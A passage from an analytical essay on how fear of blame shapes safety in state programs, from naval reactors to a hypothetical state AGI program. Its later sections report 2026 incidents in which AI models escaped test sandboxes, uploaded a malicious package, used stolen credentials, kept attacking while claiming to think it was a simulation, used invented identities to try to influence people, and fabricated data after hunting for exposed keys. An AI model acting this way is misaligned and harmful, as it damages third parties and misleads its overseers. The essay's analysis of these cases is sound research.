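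Rickover disliked shared responsibility and argued that if nobody could point to the person responsible for a failure, nobody had really been responsible. He ran the program accordingly, interviewing officers who wanted to join and going to sea on the first trials of almost every nuclear ship. Representatives at shipyards and laboratories reported directly to headquarters, so local managers could not easily hold back bad news.

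The program has operated reactors for more than 7,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) and reports no reactor accident. This is much better evidence than the 50 quiet years at a single plant in the earlier example. When no accident occurs in n independent years, a standard approximation gives an upper limit on the yearly risk, with 95 percent confidence:

**p < 3/n = 3/7,000, or about 1 in 2,300 per reactor-year**

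The reactors share designs and training, so they are not fully independent and the true limit is less certain. The calculation also relies on the program's own report that no accident has happened.

The Navy has lost two nuclear submarines, Thresher in 1963 with 129 people aboard and Scorpion in 1968 with 99. Investigators did not attribute either loss to a reactor accident. A count of reactor accidents would therefore leave out Thresher, even though a leaking pipe probably led to a reactor shutdown that left the submarine without enough power to reach the surface. Rickover's office afterwards changed procedures so crews could restart a reactor faster.

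Outsiders have a limited view of the program, and much of its work is secret. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American power stations, reviews new naval designs but cannot refuse them a license. Congress exempted Naval Reactors from oversight by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board when it created the board. GAO examined the program's laboratories and training reactors in 1991 and found no significant deficiencies. The Environmental Protection Agency has tested harbors that nuclear ships use and found no significant contamination from the ships. These checks make it unlikely that the program has hidden a large release of radioactivity, though smaller failures could escape notice.

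Strong central control has not stopped people lower down from protecting themselves. In 2007 the Navy found that sailors on the submarine Hampton had skipped required checks of the reactor's cooling water for weeks and faked the records. The Navy removed the submarine's captain from command. In 2014 it discovered widespread cheating on exams at one of its reactor training sites.

In the formula for expected blame, the director's share of responsibility, s, is close to its maximum, and the director can't easily reduce it by blaming another office. The director can therefore limit blame mainly by preventing accidents or hiding them. Secrecy makes hiding them easier, but a serious accident on a ship in a foreign port would be very hard to hide.

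Having one responsible person is only one of several possible reasons for the American naval reactor program's safety record. The Soviet navy had several fatal reactor accidents, so the technology was not safe by itself. But the American program also had steady funding, carefully selected operators and decades of experience with one basic type of reactor. Rickover's insistence on cautious designs may have mattered as much as his being the one person responsible.

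### Blame and its rivals

These four cases were chosen because they are famous, so they cannot show how often blame avoidance makes work more dangerous. Three are known for accidents or crimes, and the fourth for avoiding accidents. A secretive program with weak contractors and no disaster would probably not have been chosen. The cases are more useful for testing sweeping claims, which one clear exception can disprove.

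Rocky Flats and Naval Reactors both worked in secret, escaped most outside regulation for decades, and relied on indemnified contractors. Westinghouse and General Electric ran the Navy's reactor laboratories. Yet the two programs had very different safety records, so secrecy and contracting do not always make a program unsafe. The difference must lie partly in how the government supervised the work. Openness does not always keep a program safe either. NASA was a civilian agency whose launches the whole country could watch, and it lost two crews.

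Other causes fit many of the same facts as blame avoidance does:

| Case | Schedule | Secrecy | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windscale | Pressure to make material for the hydrogen bomb before a possible test ban | Military work; talks with the United States | Little money for a second route to the bomb |
| Challenger | Ambitious plans for more flights each year | Knowledge scattered among groups | Thiokol ranked last of four bidders on design but was the cheapest |
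| Columbia | A deadline for the space station in February 2004 | Engineers' worries did not reach the top in full | The shuttle program's purchasing power fell by about 40 percent in a decade |
| Rocky Flats | Targets for weapons production | Military work | Waste treatment competed with production |
| Naval Reactors | Military deadlines, with a director strong enough to resist them | Military work | Steady support from Congress |

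Budget seems especially important in Challenger's case, because it affected the joint before officials had any failure to excuse. NASA's selection officials wrote in 1973 that Thiokol's lower cost outweighed every other factor. The Rogers Commission found that NASA's safety program, which should have caught the resulting problems, was strong during the Moon landings but became ineffective before 1986.

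These causes can also interact with blame. A tight schedule makes a delay more blameworthy. A manager has to explain every postponed launch but usually isn't punished for an unsafe one. Even when officials impose secrecy to keep bomb designs from an enemy, it makes outsiders less likely to notice a harm.

Officials' motives are rarely observable, but private records can sometimes reveal them. The two cases with the best records do not favor the simplest version of the blame-avoidance theory. The Windscale files suggest that officials were concerned about diplomacy and public confidence, and Vaughan's NASA documents suggest that officials were sincerely mistaken about the risk. The record for Rocky Flats is less complete because most of the grand jury's evidence is still sealed.

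The evidence about what reduced the danger is clearer than the evidence about motive. In each accident case, someone physically changed or stopped the source of the hazard: Britain shut down the piles, NASA rebuilt the joint and removed the foam, and the Department of Energy stopped making plutonium cores at Rocky Flats. The hazard shrank in every case, though those who took the blame ranged from unnamed operators to a large company.

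## Who would be placed to take the blame in a state AGI program?

No government is publicly known to run a laboratory or company that builds frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. In the United States, private companies build those models, and as of December 2026 the government influences them through contracts, voluntary agreements and private pressure. A state AGI program could take several forms, which would differ in who could halt dangerous work and who would answer for it if nobody did. No country has openly tried one, so how they would work must be inferred from research on delegation and from older state programs.

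### What the US government does now

*Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes the Genesis Mission as a Department of Energy effort to double scientific productivity within a decade by using AI. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, leads it. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (Department of Energy, 2026) reports a first-year total of 297 projects. Two nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia, lead 13 projects on subjects such as fusion energy and critical minerals (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*).

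The department depends heavily on companies for this work. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that eleven companies have promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to a Genesis consortium, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI. Genesis is still not a state AGI program, because its stated aim is to speed up science and the frontier models come from the companies.

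The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on October 4, 2026, deals with those companies more directly. (Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence.") The task force coordinates federal AI policy and reports to the president and the White House chief of staff (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its three vice chairs come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. The vice president and the treasury secretary are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

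The task force owns no laboratory, and its known formal powers are slight. Its charter, adopted on October 15, gave it 120 days to decide how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting. It is commissioning a report on AI's risks and building a system through which companies will report incidents. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That week its leaders warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", which signaled that the companies would be held responsible for accidents.

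In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for technical safety controls by January 31. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

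Officials have more influence in practice than these documents suggest. An executive order in June created a voluntary 30-day review window for new models but gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch (*Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, Tech Times, 2026). By July, two people familiar with the matter were telling CNBC that the administration dictated which companies could use the newest models, though a White House official told CNBC that it does not approve releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Officials who can hold back a model without a formal decision can also say, after an accident, that the company chose to release it.

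### The case for a government project

Supporters of a government-led AGI project often compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended such a program in its 2024 annual report. It proposed long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, so even this program would rely on private firms.

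Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a longer case for a state program in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He doubted that a start-up could protect its models from a determned foreign intelligence service. He also thought that the head of a company should not have the final say over a technology that could decide wars, whereas a government has an established chain of command and constitutional checks. He argued that a secure lead over China would leave time to slow down when safety required it. He thought that contracts or a joint venture could achieve all this without formal nationalization.

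Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy. Gibbons accepts one similarity, which is that an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and the head of an AI company can individually decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But a nuclear weapon does its damage directly, while a released model does harm later, when people misuse it. Nothing in the nuclear world resembles giving the public a powerful general-purpose tool. Gibbons wants the government to have time and space to deal with the many threats from advanced AI, and a race would leave it less of both.

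Aschenbrenner and Gibbons both worry about one executive holding so much power. State ownership would move the executive's decision to a president or a program director, but would not by itself require a second person to agree. State ownership would not solve the problem of misuse either. If thousands of strangers use a model to cause harm, the public may still struggle to divide responsibility among the users, the laboratory and the official who approved the release.

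General Leslie Groves of the US Army directed the Manhattan Project, but the University of California operated Los Alamos, and DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford. DuPont, which critics had accused of profiteering from the First World War, accepted a fee of one dollar for Hanford and asked the government to cover its liability. A company that joined an AGI project might well ask for similar protection.

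### Four possible structures

The answers in this table are inferences. The exact wording of a law or contract could change any of them.

| Structure | Chain of responsibility | Who could stop a training run | Who would probably be blamed for an accident | Who would probably be blamed for falling behind a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government laboratory | President, agency head, laboratory director, government researchers | The director or anyone above | The director and agency head, then the president | The same people |
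| Contractor-operated laboratory | President, agency head, government site office, contractor, contractor's researchers | The contractor or the government | The contractor, then the agency that supervised it | The agency head, and the contractor, which could lose the work |
| Consortium of companies | President, agency head, joint board, company executives, mixed teams | Whoever the founding agreement names, or the company hosting the computers | The companies, which would accuse one another, then the agency that chose them | The board and whichever company seemed slowest |
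| Task force without ownership | President and task force chair on one side; company head and researchers on the other | The company; the government mostly by persuasion | The company, then any official who knew of the danger | The company, or officials whose reviews delayed it |

A government laboratory would have the shortest chain of command. Its researchers would be public employees, and an agency head could order a halt without consulting a company's lawyers. After an accident, the president could dismiss the agency head but would have no outside operator to accuse. The laboratory would be hard to staff because federal salaries are far below what the leading AI companies pay. It would also have to buy chips and software from private firms, as NASA bought its boosters from Thiokol, so a supplier could still take part of the blame.

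Los Alamos and Sandia are contractor-operated laboratories. The government owns each site and decides what work it wants, while the contractor hires and manages the scientists. A standard safety clause in Energy Department contracts lets the government's contracting officer stop work if the contractor is causing substantial harm or an imminent danger. The clause is better suited to a hazard like a leaking tank than to a training run, because a model's danger may not be apparent until people start using it. The contractor's managers would see worrying results first, but the contractor could lose a fee or a contract renewal if they stopped work.

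After an accident at such a laboratory, the agency could say it had set the goals and the contractor had chosen how to meet them. Officials at Rocky Flats had roughly this protection, since only the company pleaded guilty. The nuclear indemnity that contractor had would not cover an ordinary AI accident, so an AGI contractor would probably seek a new one. If it got one, taxpayers might pay for an accident that the public blamed on the company.

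A consortium would pool the researchers, models and computers of several companies. One worried company could stop a training run if the founding agreement gave every member a veto, but if the board decided by majority, it could only complain or leave. Whoever hosted the computers could switch them off, perhaps in breach of contract. After a failure, investigators would have to find out which company had written the code, which had supplied the data and who had accepted the test results. Even at HealthCare.gov, which belonged to a single agency, staff disagreed about who was in charge. But rivalry might help the investigators, because each company would have a reason to reveal the others' mistakes.

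An exclusive consortium could also leave the government with no other companies to hire. The Energy Department was able to replace Rockwell at Rocky Flats because other companies could run the plant. If every leading AI company had already joined the project, a threat to replace them would not be very credible.

A task force that doesn't own the companies would count as a state AGI program only if the government directed their work. It belongs in the comparison because the United States already has such a task force, and officials could gradually give it more control. Clayton cannot dismiss a company's head of research, and the task force has announced no power to halt a training run. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. That would give officials another organization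 to blame if the standards proved too weak.

Formal and actual lines of authority can also differ. The government's center for AI safety is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If the center overlooked a dangerous fault, investigators following the organization chart would look to the Commerce Department, even if the White House had shaped the decision.

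Congress could make responsibility clearer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues say would formalize what the administration already does. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency power to halt work. That power would take effect almost immediately, though most of the act's other measures would wait 18 months. A secretary with that power could no longer say after an accident that only the company could have stopped it.

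### Who sets the terms of use?

The Pentagon has wanted to decide how it uses the AI it buys. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when the company asked for assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, arguing that this was unlawful retaliation for the company's speech.

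The dispute is good evidence that a government may penalize a supplier for trying to limit how the government uses a model, but it is not evidence that officials were avoiding blame. An official who cared only about blame might have welcomed Anthropic's limits, because a company that helped write the rules would share responsibility for the results. By insisting on full control, the Pentagon made it harder to blame a supplier for a harmful use. Military reasons are enough to explain why it wanted that control.

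In a state AGI program, a contractor that gave up control over how its system was used would probably want legal protection in return. American military contractors already have some. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a helicopter's escape hatch, the Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that only the contractor knew about.

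In an AGI program, the duty to warn would give a contractor a selfish reason to report bad test results. But nobody can specify a trained model's behavior as precisely as the dimensions of a hatch, so courts might not extend the defense to AI. If they did, a contractor's warning would move responsibility back toward the officials who received it.

### Blame for delay

An official in a technology race can expect blame for falling behind as well as for an accident. In May 2026, Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity that set up a voluntary review process. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) note in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the order disclaimed any mandatory authority, yet a few last-minute calls were enough to stop it. Trump's explanation, quoted by the law firm Jones Walker, was that it "gets in the way" of leading China. In the order he signed in June, Trump promised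 to work "collaboratively with the private sector" (Federal Register, 2026). He may have sincerely feared losing the lead, so the episode doesn't prove that he was trying to avoid blame, but it does show that a president may see even a voluntary review as a harmful delay.

The formula for expected blame can be extended to cover both dangers. Suppose an official could wait a month for one more safety test. Let Δa be how much waiting lowers the chance of an accident, and Δr how much it raises the chance that a rival gets ahead. As before, k is the blame the official can expect if the event happens, with kₐ for an accident and kᵣ for falling behind. An official who wanted only to minimize blame would wait if

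**Δa × kₐ > Δr × kᵣ**

Suppose, using invented numbers, that waiting cuts the chance of an accident from 2 to 1 percent but raises the chance of falling behind from 20 to 30 percent. The official will wait only if an accident would bring more than ten times as much blame as falling behind.

Suppose a contractor would take half the blame for an accident, but the official would still take all the blame for losing the race because the president had made winning it a national goal. The official would then wait only if an accident would bring more than twenty times as much total blame as losing the race. The model would be just as dangerous, but the official would have less reason to test it. If the contractor took half of both kinds of blame, the official's choice would be the same as without the contractor. A structure is therefore most likely to encourage haste when it protects officials from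 blame for accidents but not for delay.

Timing could strengthen this effect. People can see when a rival releases a better model, but not which accident an extra month of testing prevented. A serious accident might also happen after the official has left office. NASA's launch managers faced a similar imbalance.

The pressure to move quickly could also reverse. Hashim and colleagues mention a poll in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. If that opinion lasted, officials might expect more blame for haste than for caution, and so find it easier to grant a contractor's request for more time. A visible AI accident could have the same effect, though perhaps only until a rival announced a breakthrough.

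Who was blamed for the delay would depend on the program's structure. In a government laboratory, officials could blame only their own staff or the budget Congress gave them. An agency that used a contractor could replace it and say it had dealt with the problem. Under a task force, the companies would blame official reviews, and officials would reply that the reviews were voluntary. Each side would therefore have a reason to keep records showing that the other had caused the delay, and those records might later help investigators work out who had known about a danger.

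### Which structure would politicians prefer?

The experiments on delegation suggest that politicians benefit when someone else formally makes the decision. In Hill's experiment, they benefited even when the delegate could not change the outcome. If the same holds for AGI, a president who mainly feared blame would prefer a task force and private developers. Officials could influence access to a model through private conversations, and a company would still formally decide to release it.

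If Congress insisted on public ownership, a president trying to avoid blame would probably choose a contractor-operated laboratory, because the contractor would be an obvious party to accuse. A government laboratory would offer the president the least protection. A consortium might make it harder for the public to tell who was responsible, but the president would have to bargain with several powerful companies.

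This inference is weak because the effects in those experiments were small, and hardly any president would design a national program around them. Money, recruitment, speed and military control would probably matter more. The first three favor using the existing companies, so a president could choose a task force or a contractor without thinking about blame. The Pentagon's insistence on control, however, favors closer government direction.

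There is also a good argument that delegation would fail to deflect blame in this case. A president who announced an AGI program, asked Congress for the money and posed with its scientists could hardly describe it later as a contractor's project. Using contractors did little to protect officials from blame over HealthCare.gov, a much smaller program. A president who hopes to take credit for winning the race needs a visible connection with the program, and that connection would also bring blame if it went wrong. Even the Super Intelligence Force, which owns nothing, has this problem, because Trump announced it personally, chose its leaders and had it report to the White House.

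The argument is weaker for officials below the president. Few voters could name the head of a program office, who might still escape notice while a contractor took the criticism. The president could also dismiss an agency head and promise a fresh start. This is again an inference, but a likely result of a presidential announcement is that the president would suffer politically while people further down lost their jobs.

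A later president could escape blame more easily. Having inherited the program, they could fault the predecessor who announced it, and could stop a training run or replace the contractor without admitting a personal mistake.

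## Could officials blame the AI system itself?

An official who has relied on software can blame it after a failure, as a minister might blame a regulator or a contractor, but this seems to give the official little protection. In American experiments, people blamed a judge for a fatal mistake at least as much when the judge had followed an algorithm's advice. Australia's government used an automated calculation to claim unlawful debts from hundreds of thousands of people, and a Royal Commission held ministers and senior officials responsible. Blaming the software can still affect safety, because people tend to fix whatever they blame for a failure.

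### How software differs from a human delegate

The head of an agency has a reason to be careful because a minister can dismiss them. Software has no career or reputation to lose. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that accountability requires someone who responds to penalties, and that staff respond because they value their rank, income and freedom. An agency can switch a program off, but this doesn't deter the next program from misbehaving.

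Officials may also find it difficult to switch the AI system off. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) treats AI as a delegate. Officials may struggle to assess it, citizens may be unable to challenge it, and an agency may be unable to replace it once experienced staff have left. In the paper's British survey experiment, people who read about efficient government AI trusted the government more but felt less in control. Trust and the sense of control both fell sharply when the description stressed any of these problems.

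In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) notes that algorithms are often easier to explain and correct than people once someone has found the fault. An agency can change a faulty formula for every case at once, while retraining thousands of clerks takes much longer. This advantage applies more to a short formula than to a frontier model, whose written reasoning may not reveal why it acted as it did.

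Responsibility for software can also spread among the person who uses it, the organization that buys it and the company that develops it. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people about AI in British public services. One described local councils as "at the mercy of vendors" when they want a product changed. After a harmful decision, a caseworker could say that the council required the software, the council could say that the company would not fix it, and the company could say that the caseworker misused it.

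Schmitz and Bryson call an arrangement in which responsibility disappears like this an "ethics sink". They argue that it results from how people design the technology and the institution, and that AI does not make it inevitable. An agency can decide in advance which human answers for each decision and give that person a way to check the system. If they are right, when an official says that nobody could have known what the software was doing, that lack of knowledge is partly the result of a choice officials made.

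### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a nearby human operator takes the blame for an automated system that the operator barely controls. This protects the technology and the organization behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, but a light in the control room had misled them. The light showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, not whether it had closed.

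In a later case, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators faulted both Vasquez and Uber's weak oversight of its drivers. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

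Vasquez had neglected a real duty, so this was not simply scapegoating. But Uber had created a job in which one person had to watch a car drive for hours and be ready to take over within seconds. People are bad at this kind of work, and a company can predict that some will fail.

Officials could create a moral crumple zone with a protective-sounding rule that a human must approve everything an AI system does. A reviewer who receives 300 requests an hour has 12 seconds for each, so the chance of finding a problem (q in the earlier test for protective rules) would be close to zero. The reviewer's name would still be on every approval. A state AGI program could put a night-shift operator in the same position by having them supervise thousands of AI agents alone.

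### Does an algorithm protect the official who uses it?

Legal scholars have worried that judges will be afraid to overrule an algorithm's advice because following it will protect them from blame, much as an expert commission can protect officials who release prisoners early.

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) tested this idea in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*. Participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk. In different versions of the story, the judge decided alone, or followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. Participants rated how much they blamed the judge, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

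| Sample | Judge followed the algorithm | Judge rejected the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 2,765 Americans, from two representative samples | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| 1,423 Americans, in a later study | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The table compares each judge with one who decided alone. In the first study, following the algorithm slightly increased the blame placed on the judge, as did following advice from a probation officer. Participants also blamed the algorithm, but they did not blame the judge any less. Their willingness to vote for the judge did not change.

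The later study offers a possible explanation. People who read that the judge had followed the algorithm were more likely to think the judge should have relied more on personal judgment, and those who thought so blamed the judge more. Ozer and colleagues treat this result cautiously, because some other difference among the participants could explain both that opinion and the blame.

A judge personally holds an office that exists to make such decisions. Officials might escape more blame when a large department automates a routine service and no identifiable person decides each case, but there is some evidence against this. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* reports a preregistered experiment in which 2,483 people in the Netherlands did not hold public organizations to a lower standard when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did.

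Making the system easier to understand may not change whom people blame either. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that an AI system's ability to explain its decisions did not affect how much people blamed the system, its developers or its users. People blamed the system itself mainly if they thought blaming a machine was a suitable response to harm.

Officials may still follow an algorithm because they expect it to protect them from blame. Ozer and colleagues cite research by Albright on bail decisions in Kentucky, which found that a lenient recommendation made judges about 50 percent more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expected part of the blame for a mistake to fall on the recommendation. The judges may also have found the recommendation informative. But if Albright is right, an algorithm can change officials' decisions even though the protection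 they expect from it is largely imaginary.

### When people can no longer blame the AI

Courts cannot make an AI system pay damages, so any fault that people assign to it must pass to someone else or to nobody. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors to study where that fault goes. The study concerned civil liability, the law on who must compensate a victim, and did not involve government.

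Each mock juror judged two of four accidents, such as an AI system deleting a business's data. They divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. The researchers then explained that the AI was not a legal person and asked the jurors to divide the fault again among the other three.

About 36 percent of the mock jurors assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. Three of them gave identical first answers about a leaked manuscript but different second answers:

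| | Victim | Deploying company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, all three jurors | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, juror A | 10% | 55% | 35% | |
| Second answer, juror B | 12% | 47% | 41% | |
| Second answer, juror C | 25% | 30% | 45% | |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the company that deployed it. Juror B increased everyone's share in proportion. Juror C gave more to the victim and the user, and reduced the company's share.

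Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases where the AI's fault moves to the victim or the user. How common it is depends on how much of the AI's share of the blame the company should have taken. Blame leaked in 71 of 97 answers (73 percent) if the company should take the AI's entire share, as juror A thought, but in 26 of 95 (27 percent) if everyone's share should rise in proportion, as in juror B's answer.

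Most jurors never blamed the AI, so these figures come from a small group. The cases also involved private companies and individuals, with no minister to dismiss and no party loyalties. If a similar pattern held in government, who benefited would depend on each body's role. If an agency deployed its own system, some of its blame might shift to the caseworker who used the system or the citizen it harmed. An agency that used a company's system would be the user, and might receive more blame.

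### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that Australia's government began in 2015 to recover welfare overpayments. People on benefits reported their income every two weeks, and the law based each payment on their earnings for that fortnight. The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the average with the fortnightly reports. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why, often by finding old payslips. Otherwise, the government could treat the average as real income and demand money back.

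Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months, lost the job and spent the next six months on benefits, correctly reporting no income. Averaged over the year, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the calculation wrongly assigns the person A$1,000 of income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits.

The software did the arithmetic correctly, but the rule was wrong. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the law did not allow debts based on averaging. Staff had sometimes used averages before automation, but automation removed many of their checks and raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

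When newspapers reported false debts in early 2017, officials did not blame the computer. Ministers said the system was working, and the department stressed that its first letters only asked for information and that recipients had a duty to report their income and reply. Much of the blame therefore fell on the people who received the letters. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, also used recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism, which the Royal Commission later called an abuse of power.

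The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the government, investigated that year and recommended clearer letters and an easier-to-use website. The department made these kinds of improvements but continued to rely on averages alone until November 2019, when it was about to concede in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. A federal judge later found that the department had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

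The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to the cabinet in 2015 and later became prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled about whether the scheme needed a new law. Morrison rejected the finding. The commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, who had run the department, did nothing of substance after learning that averaging might be illegal. It recommended referring some people for civil action or criminal prosecution.

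Automation therefore gave these officials no lasting protection, although the findings came eight years after the scheme began, when Morrison was no longer prime minister. Robodebt was also simple to investigate. Anyone could check the calculation by hand, and government files showed who had approved it and who had received the legal warnings. Investigators could not check a frontier model's reasoning by hand, but they could still ask who had approved its use and what they knew.

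### Two causes of the 2026 test incidents

In 2026, some of Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests built by Irregular, a security-testing company. In each test, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but someone had left a connection open.

In the most serious incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used a password or key from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target.

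Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) described the first three known incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models' alignment, meaning how well their behavior matches what their developers intend. Anthropic named Irregular, but said it would approach the repairs as if the responsibility were its own. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular blamed "human oversight", meaning a slip, for its choice of a real company's name, and said the incident revealed nothing particularly notable about any specific model. CyberScoop repeated that explanation in its headline, *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*.

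On September 9, Anthropic withdrew its first diagnosis. It still considered the open connection the immediate cause, but now described the models' misaligned behavior as a second failure. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. When Anthropic's researchers reran the model from points in the record with clearer evidence that the systems were real, it usually continued the attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic said it had been wrong to make strong claims about what the model believed based only on its written reasoning.

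People who chose different causes would blame different people and make different repairs. The repairs come from the September assessment and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), but who would be blamed is an inference.

| Chosen cause | Who would probably be blamed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The open connection | Irregular's engineers, and the Anthropic staff who relied on them | Seal the test, check it before every run and stop any run that reaches the internet |
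| Unclear instructions | Whoever wrote the instructions | Say which systems are off limits, and make sure the task is possible |
| Misaligned behavior | Anthropic's training staff, and the managers who chose which version to release | Remove training tasks that reward cheating, and add tasks that reward stopping |
| A failure to notice the misalignment | The staff who tested the model before release | Test models in settings that mix real and simulated clues |

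The third row shows that blaming the model does not always excuse people. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with tasks designed to teach it appropriate limits. Staff found the other version more usable, and Anthropic chose that one. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out those tasks was a mistake and probably made the model's behavior worse.

The change of diagnosis does not look like simple blame avoidance, since the July account let Anthropic share responsibility with a supplier, while the September one drew attention to Anthropic's own decisions. But Anthropic had also agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, so a misleading account might not have lasted. Readers could still choose the more comfortable cause. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, a news report on the September assessment, said the cause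 was not a model deciding to break out.

Harm needed both an open connection and a model that would use it to attack. In simplified form:

**p = a × b**

Here a is the chance that a test can reach real systems, and b is the chance that the model attacks them if it can. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Suppose, with invented figures for the network, that better checks reduce a from 10 to 1 percent:

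| Repair | Chance of harm if the test should be sealed | Chance of harm if the test needs the internet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 80% |
| Better network checks | 0.8% | 80% |
| Better-behaved model | 3% | 30% |
| Both | 0.3% | 30% |

Real incidents were far rarer than this. Irregular put them at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and Anthropic's figures come from a task the model could solve only by going outside its limits. The table shows only how the repairs combine. Fixing the network is the most useful repair if the test should be sealed, but it does nothing if testers connect the model to the internet on purpose.

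The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a test of the second kind in July 2026. It deliberately gave models from Anthropic and OpenAI internet access and turned off the companies' security filters, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026). The institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts (Willison, 2026). In the most serious episode, Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence people who maintain public software. The institute said the attempts failed and that it knew of no real harm.

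Officials at the institute could blame the companies for how the models behaved, and the companies could blame the institute for connecting the models to the internet. But if a state AGI program had trained the model, officials who said it had misbehaved would be admitting a fault in how the program trained or tested it.

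## How would fear of blame shape secrecy, testing and release?

If officials in a state AGI program feared blame, they would have reasons to classify its failures along with its secrets, to prefer tests they could cite later, and to release a model once delay looked worse for them than a distant accident. Each of these choices can also have an honest purpose, and some would make the model safer. Current practice at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body whose security test went wrong in July 2026, is the best guide to how a program might handle a model.

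Suppose the director of a government laboratory has a new model that, when it gets stuck on a long task, looks for passwords nobody gave it and uses them. Something similar has happened at OpenAI. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that a model that could not retrieve some earnings data searched public code for exposed access keys, and eventually made the data up.

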